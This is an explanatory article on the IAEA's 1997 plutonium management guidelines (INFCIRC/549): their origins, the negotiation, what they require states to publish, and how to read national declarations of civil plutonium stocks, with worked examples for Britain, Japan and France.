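# Voluntary declarations of civil plutonium under the 1997 management guidelines

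## Separated plutonium and the origin of the guidelines

The Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium are a voluntary arrangement under which nine states publish yearly figures for the plutonium in their civil nuclear programmes. Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted them at the end of 1997. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, published the text in March 1998 as Information Circular 549, and specialists usually call it INFCIRC/549. No treaty obliges the nine states to publish, and the IAEA circulates their yearly declarations without checking them. China has made no declaration for any year after 2016.

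The guidelines deal mainly with separated plutonium, which is plutonium chemically extracted from spent reactor fuel. They do not cover highly enriched uranium (HEU), the other material states use to make nuclear weapons.

### How a civil programme comes to hold plutonium

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but it forms in every reactor that runs on uranium. Most of the uranium in the fuel is uranium-238, an isotope that does not fission easily. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns within days, through two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which fissions easily. Part of this new plutonium fissions in the reactor. Noboru Oi, a senior IAEA official, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1998) that this produces nearly 40% of the electricity from a uranium-fuelled power reactor. The rest of the plutonium leaves the reactor in the spent fuel, and makes up about 1% of the spent fuel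 from the common light-water reactor.

Recovering that 1% requires reprocessing the fuel. After the fuel has cooled in storage for some years, a plant dissolves it and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. The plutonium usually ends up as an oxide powder. Mixed with uranium oxide, it becomes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which many ordinary reactors can burn in place of some of their low-enriched uranium.

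The case for reprocessing looked stronger in the 1960s than it does now. Carlson, Spector and Pomper (2018), in *The Other Fissile Material*, trace civil reprocessing to two practical worries: some early fuel, such as the magnesium-clad rods of British reactors, did not keep well in storage, and countries like France had little uranium of their own. Planners also expected uranium to become scarce everywhere and breeder reactors to take over. A breeder uses fast neutrons to make more plutonium from uranium-238 than it consumes, so it can draw energy from uranium that ordinary reactors leave mostly unused. It needs plutonium to start and reprocessing to keep going. But nuclear power grew slowly, prospectors found plenty of uranium, and breeders proved troublesome and expensive. That left MOX fuel as the main outlet for plutonium. Carlson and colleagues put its price at about $22,500 per kilogram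 in 2018; their figures imply roughly $1,800 for the low-enriched uranium fuel it replaces.

Reprocessing continued nonetheless. By 1979 the British and French plants had signed large contracts with foreign utilities that ran for decades, and separated plutonium accumulated as a result. According to Oi, the world's power reactors discharged about 10,500 tonnes of spent fuel in 1997, and reprocessing plants treated about 3,000 tonnes. The plants separated about 24 tonnes of plutonium, of which reactors used nine tonnes and the other 15 went into storage.

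### Why separated plutonium is the sensitive kind

A tonne of spent uranium fuel contains roughly 10 kg of plutonium. To get it, a thief would have to move a heavy object whose radiation could kill anyone close to it, then extract the plutonium in a shielded, remotely operated plant. *Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how US officials based the "spent fuel standard" on these obstacles, under which surplus weapon plutonium counts as safely disposed of once it is about as hard to recover as the plutonium in spent fuel. A government with a reprocessing plant can still overcome these obstacles, and Oi points out that the radiation, which provides much of the protection, fades within about 200 years.

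Reprocessing at once removes the barrier that protects plutonium in spent fuel. *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) describes separated plutonium in a "bottle, tank or canister" as an easy target for diversion. Fresh MOX fuel is only slightly less vulnerable. It gives off little radiation, and a chemist can separate its uranium and plutonium oxides without much difficulty, so the IAEA asks for the same physical security around MOX as around pure plutonium. A state that holds a stock of either also has what Carlson and colleagues call a break-out option. If it had prepared, it could have weapons within months, or by some estimates weeks, of deciding to abandon its non-proliferation commitments.

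This plutonium comes from power stations and differs from weapon-grade plutonium, which NTI's *Managing Stocks of Separated Plutonium to Mitigate Security Risks* defines in the usual way as more than 90% plutonium-239. A weapons programme gets weapon-grade plutonium by taking fuel out of the reactor early. Power companies leave fuel in for years, and over that time some of the plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes. The resulting mixture, reactor-grade plutonium, is hotter and more radioactive to work with. It also emits stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core and so reduce the yield.

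Proliferation specialists do not seriously dispute that a bomb made of reactor-grade plutonium would explode, but they disagree about how good a weapon it would be and who could build it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, made the strongest claim in a 1994 paper, that small quantities would be enough for efficient, powerful bombs as well as crude ones. Others rely on a weaker claim. NTI's *Strengthening the Security of Plutonium* (2021) notes that even a weak or unreliable device might interest a proliferator or a terrorist group. Carlson and colleagues think a state could use civil plutonium in deployed weapons and a terrorist group could use it in an improvised one, but that any plutonium bomb requires an implosion design, which is much harder for amateurs than the simple "gun" design that works with HEU. They also advise operators to avoid producing weapon-grade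 material in civil plants, which suggests that the grade matters. The negotiators of the guidelines did not distinguish between reactor-grade and weapon-grade plutonium.

The IAEA counts plutonium in significant quantities of 8 kg, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in conversion and machining, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Some critics think it is far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a Natural Resources Defense Council proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg. Even at 8 kg, a tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities, and the 15 tonnes that went into storage in 1997 are almost 1,900.

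### What safeguards covered, and what they left open

Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections by which the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material. How much of a country's material they cover depends on its status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise in the treaty never to acquire them, so all of their plutonium ought to be in peaceful use, and they accept inspection of all of it ("full-scope" safeguards). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It leaves them free to hold military stocks and does not require them to admit inspectors. Each has signed a voluntary-offer agreement, under which it lists civil facilities and the IAEA may choose some to inspect. In the 1990s Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, also covered all civil material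 in France and Britain; Britain left Euratom in 2020. But Schaper (1998), in *The Case for Universal Full-Scope Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, observed that both countries could withdraw material for defence, at which point Euratom's controls on it lapsed. India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the treaty and accept inspectors only at particular sites.

Full-scope safeguards also leave a gap, because they are designed to detect diversion and do not limit accumulation. The US Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that a treaty member under full inspection may still acquire and stockpile weapon-usable material. Its neighbours can then only hope that inspectors would detect any diversion, and do so early enough for them to act. Governments had worried about this long before the guidelines, and had tried several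 times to address it by taking the material out of national control.

### The storage plans that failed

In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international authority should own or control uranium mines and all plants making bomb material. The Soviet Union refused because it wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons first and regarded inspections as a threat to its sovereignty. President Eisenhower returned to the idea in 1953, when he proposed an international bank of nuclear material. Part of his proposal survived in Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's founding statute, which gives the agency the right to require states to deposit excess plutonium with it, to be returned when they need it for peaceful use. No state has ever tried to activate the provision.

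Interest in storing plutonium internationally revived after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from an ostensibly peaceful research programme. Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan were meanwhile trying to obtain reprocessing plants. In 1977 the IAEA warned in its bulletin that national plutonium stockpiles could become a significant cause of insecurity and tension between states. In December 1978 its Director General convened an expert group on international plutonium storage to work out how the agency might use Article XII.A.5.

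The premise was that states would place under international control any separated plutonium they did not currently need. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, reports that the group could not agree on what counted as "excess", where the stores should be, or on what terms a state could have its plutonium back. The terms of return were the hardest to settle, because they in effect determined whether an international agency could refuse a government its own plutonium. Under the strict version, a government would file a statement of use, and the IAEA would judge it before releasing anything. Under the loose version, a state would register its surplus and could take it back on request.

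For three years the group developed a single scheme. Early in 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, and three other countries replied with a scheme stricter than the original, according to de Montmollin (1983), in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*. The experts sent all three to the IAEA's Board of Governors without recommending any. Turrentine (1983), writing from the US arms control agency in *International Plutonium Storage*, was already asking how to keep the concept alive and make it attractive to the countries that held the plutonium, but nobody found a way. The Director General asked the Board to let the study continue, but the Board did not approve. Carlson and colleagues explain that the states with civil plutonium programmes saw no need for multilateral involvement. Berkhout reaches much the same conclusion about all the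 plans since 1946, writing that governments thought they would lose control of their fuel policy for too little gain in security, and maintained that existing safeguards were enough.

### The negotiation of 1992 to 1997

A decade later, the holders themselves had reasons to want guidelines. The civil surplus was growing. A mid-1990s analysis on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website put it at slightly more than 100 tonnes and projected a peak of about 150 tonnes, around 2000 at the earliest. By late 1997, Berkhout already put the surplus at about 150 tonnes, and Oi put it at 170. The forecasts they cited differed even more. Oi reported an IAEA projection that stocks would soon level off at around 130 tonnes, while Berkhout reproduced one that reached 250 tonnes by 2010. The 20-tonne difference between the two estimates for 1997 equals 2,500 significant quantities, and outsiders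 had no good way to resolve it without a common set of official figures.

Disarmament was about to add to the stocks of separated plutonium, as Russia and the United States each expected to remove at least 50 tonnes from dismantled warheads. Shea noted in *Science & Global Security* that none of the nuclear-weapon states had a specific obligation to submit surplus military material to international control.

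The third pressure fell mostly on Japan. Kitamura (1996) points out in *Japan's Plutonium Program* that Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons to operate both enrichment and reprocessing plants. Shipments of plutonium to Japan had also drawn criticism abroad. Schaper describes how Japan tried to persuade other states that its programme had no military purpose and to win toleration for it through openness. Berkhout names the Japanese government as the chief sponsor of the talks. This helps to explain why the guidelines rely on disclosure rather than limits, since Japan meant to go on separating plutonium and had good reason to prefer disclosure.

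The IAEA initiated the talks. At the end of 1992 its Director General, Hans Blix, invited several states to discuss plutonium management, and in December the agency began a series of meetings with the countries that had the largest civil stocks. The old storage idea came up again. A year later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, the IAEA convened an unofficial study of ways to manage plutonium. The participants then decided to settle the matter among themselves rather than have the agency mediate. The nine continued as a working group independent of the IAEA, which provided a meeting place and, like Euratom, attended as an observer.

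The institute gives no reason for that decision, and neither do Oi, Schaper or Berkhout, but the earlier history suggests one. The storage talks, held under the IAEA and open to all its members, broke up when states with little or no plutonium wanted different terms from states with a great deal. In a smaller group, only governments that would have to carry out the rules had a say in writing them. Not having the IAEA as chair may also have kept Article XII.A.5, which gives the agency the power to demand deposits, off the agenda. Three of the nuclear-weapon states, China, Russia and the United States, were also still unfamiliar with regular international oversight of civil material, and Schaper found them reluctant, in varying degrees, to commit to it. These explanations are inferences, but they fit what the group later accepted and rejected.

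In December 1993 the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, called for an international plutonium regime, and in 1995 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for greater transparency about civil stocks. In the talks on the guidelines, the United States wanted states to report their HEU as well. The Europeans and the Russians objected that HEU, unlike plutonium, was a valuable traded commodity and that figures for it were commercially confidential. Russia was selling HEU for research reactors at the time, and European enrichment companies were seeking deals over diluted weapon uranium. The United States also proposed guidelines for a specific timetable to reduce civil plutonium stocks. The other parties rejected this too, so a state could comply fully with the guidelines even if its stock rose every year. Berkhout remarks that several of these parties faced large and growing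 stockpiles for the foreseeable future.

Germany wanted the nuclear-weapon states to make a firm commitment to put plutonium from dismantled warheads under international safeguards, and it objected to the qualifying phrase "as soon as practicable". The phrase stayed, with slight variations, in the notes that all five states sent to the IAEA. The negotiators also argued over whether the guidelines should apply to military plutonium once a government had "designated" it as no longer needed for defence, or once it had "declared" it so. In Schaper's classification, designation is a national decision and declaration an international announcement, so designation would bring material in sooner. China in particular found any obligation affecting its fuel cycle too intrusive.

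The nine states had settled the text by autumn 1997, keeping the word "designated", and each then sent the IAEA a diplomatic note with the guidelines attached. The notes, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), are nearly identical, but they differ on points the states had disputed. China and Russia took back much of what "designated" had conceded by stating that they would report plutonium released from defence only after they had transferred it to peaceful use. They promise to submit this ex-military material to safeguards, whereas Britain, France and the United States make the same promise for all their civil plutonium. Seven governments declare that HEU should have similar guidelines and that they intend to consult on them. These include the European governments, even though European opposition had helped to keep HEU out of the 1997 text. The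 Chinese and Russian notes omit that paragraph.

France dated its note 28 November 1997, and the other eight states dated theirs 1 December. All nine said they hoped other states with civil plutonium would adopt similar policies. The IAEA published the notes and the guidelines together on 16 March 1998.

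## What the guidelines commit a state to publish

The guidelines have fifteen paragraphs and three annexes, but only paragraph 14 deals with publication. The other paragraphs define which plutonium is covered, set rules for handling and exporting it, and state in general terms how much a country should hold. The full text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), with the nine cover notes.

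### Nine notes in place of a treaty

Each of the nine governments states in its own note that it has "decided to adopt" the guidelines as policies. The common text has blanks for the government's name, and the governments never signed a joint document. They describe these policies as part of how they implement the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their safeguards agreements. Those agreements are binding but do not require a state to publish its stocks, so the promise to publish is made only in the notes and the attached text.

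Although the declarations are voluntary, governments have called publishing them a commitment. On 2 December 1997 a British minister, John Battle, told Parliament that participating countries "accept a new commitment to publish", according to Hansard (1997), the official record of debates. Japan used the same word in 2019, in a note that the IAEA summarises on its web page *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*. But no provision in the guidelines enforces the commitment. They create no secretariat, no procedure for one state to complain about another, and no penalty for failing to publish. They call for annual statements but set no deadline. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), in *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004), a background paper last revised in 2010, remarks that this "at-will" character lets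 each country choose its own timing.

The nine states had an informal forum of their own. ISIS's *Civil Separated Plutonium Stocks* (2000), the agenda of a Washington conference in March 2000, lists the Swiss diplomat Andreas Friedrich as chairman of the "Informal Consultations Group on Plutonium". The guidelines do not mention this group or give it any powers.

Paragraph 14 commits a government to "publish" its figures but does not mention the IAEA. Britain published its first set by placing a copy in the library of the House of Commons. The IAEA circulates the figures because each government asked it in a note to send the guidelines and any later statements to all member states for their information. It issues each country's statements as a numbered series of addenda to INFCIRC/549. It has no deadline, and the delay has varied a good deal. A note that Germany dated November 2001 was circulated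 in September 2002, whereas Japan's note with its figures for 2017 was circulated on the day Japan dated it. Circulation implies no judgement of the contents. Carlson and colleagues point out that there is no mechanism for checking whether the participating states follow the guidelines.

### Which plutonium counts

Paragraph 1 affirms that every state has an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and a "sovereign responsibility" for its own nuclear material. It calls for special care with materials that can be made into explosive components without transmutation or further enrichment. Both plutonium and HEU fit this description, but the paragraph excludes HEU from the guidelines, along with the plutonium in spent fuel. The governments undertake only to manage these two materials with the same sense of responsibility.

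The guidelines cover unirradiated plutonium, which paragraph 2 lists as separated plutonium, plutonium in fresh MOX fuel, plutonium in other unirradiated fabricated products, and plutonium being made into any of these. Once a MOX assembly has been irradiated in a reactor, its plutonium counts only toward the spent-fuel estimate unless the fuel has been reprocessed.

Paragraph 4 excludes material containing more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope used as a heat source in spacecraft and considered by NTI to be impractical for a nuclear explosive. It also excludes gram quantities and the plutonium in measuring instruments, both tiny compared with national stocks of many tonnes. Finally, it excludes material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, or on which it has ended safeguards, for instance because recovering the plutonium is not practical.

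The boundary with military stocks affects much larger quantities. Under paragraph 3, the guidelines apply to all plutonium in peaceful activities, and to other plutonium once its government has designated it as no longer required for defence. The government alone decides whether and when to make that designation, so the guidelines don't cover weapon stocks or any plutonium that a nuclear-weapon state no longer needs but has not designated. Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland have no such discretion because the Non-Proliferation Treaty confines all their plutonium to peaceful use.

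### Handling, accounting and exports

Paragraphs 5 to 9 mostly repeat obligations the nine states had already accepted on non-proliferation, radiation protection, nuclear safety and physical security, but some provisions are more specific. Operators may store more than 15 grams of separated plutonium only at reprocessing plants, fabrication plants or sites the government has authorised, and the government should bear in mind that fewer sites are easier to guard. Annex A sets three levels of protection. Quantities from 15 to 500 grams require only controlled access to the area. Above 500 grams, the plutonium must be behind a physical barrier under constant surveillance. From 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity, only people the authorities have found trustworthy may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that could respond to an attack.

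Paragraph 9 describes the accounting system from which any national total has to come. An operator divides a plant into "material balance areas" and records what enters and leaves each one. The book inventory is the amount that should be in an area:

book inventory = last measured stock + receipts − shipments and other removals

From time to time the operator measures the plutonium actually present, known as the physical inventory, and compares it with the records. The operator must also estimate the uncertainty of the measurements and have a procedure for cases in which the sender and receiver of a batch measure different amounts. Paragraph 9 calls for regular verification of the records but does not specify who should carry it out. A government that follows the paragraph therefore knows a good deal about how reliable its total is. It has not promised to publish any of that information,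 and the annual statement has no place for discrepancies or margins of error.

Paragraphs 10 to 12 cover exports, which ISIS regards as the part where the guidelines go further than existing agreements. The exporting government must obtain formal assurances from the recipient government before more than 50 grams of plutonium go, in any twelve-month period, to any one state without nuclear weapons. The recipient government promises to use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes, keep it under IAEA safeguards, protect it physically, and not pass it to a third country without the exporter's consent.

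For separated plutonium, paragraph 11 adds a certificate stating the quantity, approximate delivery date, destination, intended use and timetable for use. The two governments then discuss the shipment, taking into account what the recipient has published about its holdings and strategy. This is the only practical use the guidelines give the published figures. An exporter could see that a customer's stock is growing and ask why it needs more, but the guidelines do not oblige the exporter to refuse.

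On a literal reading, the certificate and the discussion do not apply to MOX fuel, which paragraph 2 lists as a separate category. Carlson and colleagues say that reprocessing countries usually return plutonium to their customers as MOX. Such shipments need the formal assurances but no timetable for use. A footnote lets members of the European Community apply the export rules among themselves in the light of their Euratom Treaty obligations.

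### The aim of balancing supply and demand

Paragraph 13 comes closest to a limit on stocks. In it, a government commits to managing plutonium in ways that fit its national fuel-cycle decisions and lead to peaceful use or safe, permanent disposal. The government's strategy will "take into account" the risk of proliferation, the protection of people and the environment, the resource value of the plutonium, the costs, and "the importance of balancing supply and demand". Demand includes "reasonable working stocks for nuclear operations", and supply and demand should balance "as soon as practical".

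NTI reads this as a goal that states should not separate plutonium for stockpiling or faster than they load it into reactors. Carlson and colleagues read it in much the same way. That fairly describes the paragraph's purpose, but the wording is weaker, because balance is one consideration among several and some of the others conflict with it. For example, a government that sees its plutonium as fuel for future breeder reactors can cite its "resource value" as a reason to keep it.

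The guidelines do not define a reasonable working stock. Carlson and colleagues suggest that it is generally one to three years of throughput, depending on how fast the fabrication plant works, when reactors need loading, and how many spare fuel assemblies operators want in case some are defective. The world's reactors used about nine tonnes of plutonium in 1997, which implies a working stock of 9 to 27 tonnes. Estimates of the civil surplus were then 150 to 170 tonnes, so the states that adopted paragraph 13 were very far from balance. Carlson and colleagues list ways to approach balance, such as closing reprocessing plants, postponing new ones or running them below capacity. The guidelines require none of these steps, and several participating states were still having trouble reaching a balance in 2018.

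### The three publications

Paragraph 14 gives the purpose of publication as greater transparency and public understanding. A government undertakes to publish:

- occasional brief statements of its national strategy for nuclear power and the fuel cycle, and of its general plans for its plutonium, under 14(i);
- an annual statement of its holdings of all plutonium subject to the guidelines, under 14(ii);
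- an annual estimate of the plutonium in its spent civil reactor fuel, under 14(iii).

Annexes B and C contain the forms for the two annual statements, both of which give figures as of 31 December. This changed little for Britain, which had already published figures for its civil plutonium as of 31 March for eleven years. Battle told Parliament that Britain would move to the December date to make international comparison easier. The guidelines set no frequency for the strategy statements, so it is hard to tell when one is overdue.

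On the forms, a state reports national totals in a few broad categories. It does not have to name its sites, list how much plutonium it separated or used during the year, or, as Carlson and colleagues note, give the plutonium's isotopic composition. A state can therefore complete the form without disclosing whether any of its civil plutonium is weapon-grade.

### How the national notes differ

According to a footnote, the guidelines are to be read alongside the note each government sent with them. Where the note is worded more narrowly than the guidelines, the note is therefore the better guide to what that government promised.

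| State | Publications promised | When former military plutonium enters the published figures | Civil plutonium it intends to place under safeguards | Similar guidelines for HEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Germany, Japan, Switzerland | All three | Not applicable | No new pledge, as safeguards already cover all of it | In favour |
| Britain, France | All three | On designation | All, under the IAEA or Euratom | In favour |
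| United States | All three | On designation | All, under the IAEA | In favour |
| Russia | All three | After transfer to peaceful use | Only what it transfers from military activities | Not mentioned |
| China | 14(i) and 14(ii) only | After transfer to peaceful use | Only what it transfers from military activities | Not mentioned |

China is the only state that limited the kinds of information it would publish. The other eight wrote that they would publish "regular information" on how they carry out their responsibilities. China added the words "as specified in paragraphs 14(i) and (ii)", which leaves out the spent-fuel estimate in paragraph 14(iii), even though the text attached to its note includes that paragraph. Outsiders therefore have no official figure for the plutonium that China could separate by reprocessing its spent fuel.

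The Chinese and Russian reservation about former military plutonium delays only the publications under 14(i) and 14(ii). Judging by the wording, the rules on storage, security and accounting still apply from the moment of designation, although the public cannot see whether the government follows them. The reservation has a large effect on the published totals. For the end of 2016, Carlson and colleagues list 49.4 tonnes for the United States and 57.2 tonnes for Russia, but the two totals are not directly comparable. The US figure consists entirely of plutonium that the government had declared excess to its national security needs, while the Russian figure excludes another 40 to 50 tonnes that Russia had said it would release from its military programme but had not yet released.

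The Chinese and Russian safeguards pledges do not cover new civil plutonium separated from power-reactor fuel, because it has never been in military hands. Britain, France and the United States included such plutonium in their pledges, though they too promised only to take the necessary steps "on a voluntary basis" and when practicable. Britain and France kept the option of Euratom inspection in place of the IAEA's. Russia and the United States each added that they intended to work with the other and with the IAEA on verifying plutonium that they had designated as surplus to defence. This is the only pledge in the nine notes to verify such material before its transfer to civil use.

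Seven notes called for a common text on HEU, but no such text followed. ISIS found that by 2010 three of the governments behind the notes, Britain, France and Germany, were each regularly including figures for civil HEU in their plutonium declarations. The guidelines do not require this, and the standard forms have no line for it.

### Changing the text

In paragraph 15 the governments say they are willing to exchange experience, help each other with practical problems, and join in a review of the guidelines "at an agreed time not less than five years" after they notified the IAEA. A review could therefore take place no earlier than the end of 2002. The paragraph sets no deadline, so no review is required unless the governments agree on a date.

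The governments have changed the guidelines once, and only on physical protection. In 1997 paragraph 7 referred to the third revision of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on guarding nuclear material. That reference became out of date when the agency revised the recommendations again. Germany sent a note with a new paragraph 7 on 23 January 2007, and seven more governments did the same by 7 February. Belgium followed on 22 October 2008. The agency published the notes in August 2009 as INFCIRC/549/Mod.1, under the title *Communications received from certain Member States concerning their Policies* (2009).

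Eight of the governments now refer to INFCIRC/225 "as revised", so that they take account of later versions without amending the guidelines again. Russia's paragraph, in the agency's French edition, *Communications reçues de certains États Membres* (2009), instead names the fourth revision and any later ones, which has much the same effect. No government changed paragraph 14 or the reporting forms. Without a treaty, each state has to announce the new wording for itself, and this technical correction took more than two and a half years from the first note to publication, although none of them opposed it.

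A year later, in September 2010, ISIS proposed a much broader revision. It said the guidelines had unquestionably made civil plutonium stocks more transparent, but that some declarations remained incomplete and the states had not agreed on how to report surplus military plutonium. It wanted the nine states to meet and review the guidelines, to make their declarations more accurate and complete, and to consider adding civil HEU and their total military stocks of plutonium. It also wanted them to invite other countries with civil plutonium to take part, and named India, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden as missing. ISIS connected these proposals to the Nuclear Security Summit held in Washington that April, where governments had promised to promote measures to secure, account for and consolidate HEU and plutonium.

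The proposals require very different amounts of political will. Fuller declarations would need little new text, because the existing forms already cover most of the missing figures. Inviting more states and adding HEU would follow wishes that most of the governments had already stated in their notes. Declaring total military stocks would be a much bigger step, since it would remove the boundary in paragraph 3 that lets each nuclear-weapon state decide what to disclose. Eight years after the ISIS proposals, Carlson and colleagues still counted the same nine participants, and the IAEA lists no modification of the guidelines since 2009.

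## How to read an annual declaration

A declaration normally consists of a short diplomatic note and two forms of about a page each. The first form, Annex B of the guidelines, covers unirradiated plutonium and is the source of the figures people quote for a country's civil stock. The second, Annex C, covers the plutonium in spent reactor fuel. Both show the previous year's figure in brackets beside each entry.

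Governments sometimes use the bracketed figures for the previous year to correct a mistake. Germany did so in 2023 for a spent-fuel figure from the end of 2021, as it explained in the note reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Germany Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2023). For the previous year, the bracketed figure in the newest declaration is therefore more reliable than the one first published.

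### The four lines and three notes of Annex B

The four lines roughly follow the order in which the industry handles plutonium. Line 1 is separated plutonium in the product stores of reprocessing plants. Line 2 is plutonium that a plant is making into fuel, including unfinished products. Line 3 is plutonium in finished products, mainly fresh MOX fuel, at reactors or elsewhere. Line 4 is separated plutonium anywhere else, for example at a research centre. The standard form in the IAEA circular has no line for a total. Britain and France print one anyway, but otherwise readers have to add up the four lines.

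Three notes follow lines 1 to 4. Note (i) shows how much of the plutonium in those lines belongs to foreign bodies. Note (ii) shows how much plutonium the state has in other countries, which those lines exclude. Note (iii) shows how much plutonium is in international shipment and has not yet reached the recipient state.

The British entries below come from *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, publishes on its website. The Japanese entries come from *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2025), by Japan's Cabinet Office.

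| Annex B entry, 31 December 2024 (tonnes) | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1: product stores at reprocessing plants | 137.5 | 3.8 |
| Line 2: in fabrication or unfinished products | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Line 3: fresh MOX fuel and other finished products | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Line 4: separated plutonium elsewhere | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Sum of lines 1 to 4 | 140.9 | 8.6 |
| Note (i): foreign-owned, included above | 24.1 | 0 |
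| Note (ii): held abroad, not included above | 0 | 35.8 |
| Note (iii): in international shipment | 0 | 0 |

Almost 98% of the plutonium in Britain is on line 1, which suggests that the stock is in long-term storage rather than on its way to reactors. By contrast, France's form for the end of 2023, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from France Concerning Its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2024), lists 63.2 tonnes in product stores and 39.1 tonnes in finished products. For the United States, *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*, a yearly summary by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, lists 44.8 of the 49.4 tonnes on line 4, most of it probably in weapon components. Line 4, which covers plutonium held "elsewhere", can therefore include material at a few laboratories in one country and parts of nuclear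 weapons in another.

Governments sort their plutonium differently. France puts material still in process at its reprocessing plants on line 4, whereas Japan appears to count it on line 1, so comparing national totals is safer than comparing single lines. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Japan Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2024) shows that Japan has also reworded note (iii). In the standard form, lines 1 to 4 include plutonium in shipment, but in Japan's version they do not, so a reader would have to add it to get the total. Japan's entry for plutonium in shipment has been zero in recent years, so the change has not affected the totals.

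### Plutonium in spent fuel

Annex C has three lines: spent fuel at reactor sites, spent fuel waiting at reprocessing plants, and spent fuel held elsewhere. All the entries are estimates, since nobody has yet extracted the plutonium. The quantities are much larger than those in Annex B. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, tabulates participating states' declarations for the end of 2024. The eight states that reported had about 1,790 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel between them, of which the United States had 841 tonnes and Britain had 31.

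The first line counts only fuel that has left the reactor. MOX fuel that has started to fission therefore appears on neither form until the operator unloads it. Plutonium that forms in uranium fuel is also missing from both forms until then. In a footnote to its form for the end of 2022, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America Concerning its Policies* (2023), the United States estimated that its working civil reactors contained 64 tonnes of plutonium that the form did not show.

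Annex C has no notes on ownership, so foreign fuel awaiting reprocessing is counted only in the country where it is held. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that the declarations also don't specify whether the estimates allow for the decay of plutonium-241. Half of this isotope decays into americium in about 14 years, so an estimate that isn't adjusted for decay gradually becomes too high.

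### What the rounding hides

Governments round each Annex B entry to the nearest 100 kg and report anything under 50 kg as "less than 50 kg". At 8 kg per significant quantity, 100 kg is 12.5 significant quantities. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organisation, estimates that an advanced weapons programme needs as little as 3.5 kg for one bomb, in which case 100 kg would be enough for 28 bombs.

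Rounding can put each line off by up to 50 kg, so the sum of the four can be off by up to 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. An entry of "less than 50 kg", which Belgium uses in several categories, could mean anything from a few grams to six significant quantities. In Annex C, figures are rounded to the nearest 1,000 kg, and the threshold for small amounts is 500 kg. Some governments report more precisely than the guidelines require. Switzerland reports less than 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium, and France gives its foreign-owned plutonium to the nearest 10 kg.

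Rounding can also make a small change look large. Japan's four lines add up to 8.7 tonnes for the end of 2023 and 8.6 tonnes for the end of 2024, an apparent fall of 100 kg, or more than twelve significant quantities. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives these totals in its yearly summaries, the earlier of which is *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023*. But the kilogram figures from Japan's Cabinet Office are 8,640 and 8,634, a fall of 6 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. The difference arose because 63 kg moved from the unfinished to the finished category at a fuel plant. This took line 2 from 3,358 kg to 3,295 kg, and so from 3.4 to 3.3 tonnes after rounding, while line 3 stayed at 1.4.

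An error of 50 kg is about 0.04% of a stock the size of Britain's. The forms are precise enough to show how large a stock is and whether it is growing over the years, but not to reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Detecting such a loss depends on the plant's own accounts and on inspections.

### Custody and ownership

A state has custody of the plutonium on its territory, whoever owns it. It owns the plutonium that belongs to it or its companies, wherever that is. The two figures differ because British and French plants reprocessed fuel for foreign customers and still store some of the plutonium. A table of the first declarations, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Key Unirradiated Civil Plutonium Inventories*, uses this formula to get from one to the other:

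owned = held in the state + held abroad − foreign-owned plutonium in the state

The plutonium a country owns is the amount it holds at home, plus the amount it owns abroad, minus the amount it holds for others. At the end of 2024, Britain owned 140.9 + 0 − 24.1 = 116.8 tonnes. France held 113.7 tonnes, of which 14.45 belonged to others, so it owned 99.25 tonnes, not counting any plutonium it had abroad (less than 50 kg a year earlier). Japan held only 8.6 tonnes at home, all its own, but it had another 21.713 tonnes in Britain and 14.079 in France. It therefore owned 44.4 tonnes, about five times as much as it held at home.

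| Plutonium on 31 December 2024 (tonnes) | By custody | By ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 140.9 | 116.8 |
| France | 113.7 | 99.25 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| United States | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Others | close to 0 | about 2.8 |
| Total | about 379 | about 379 |

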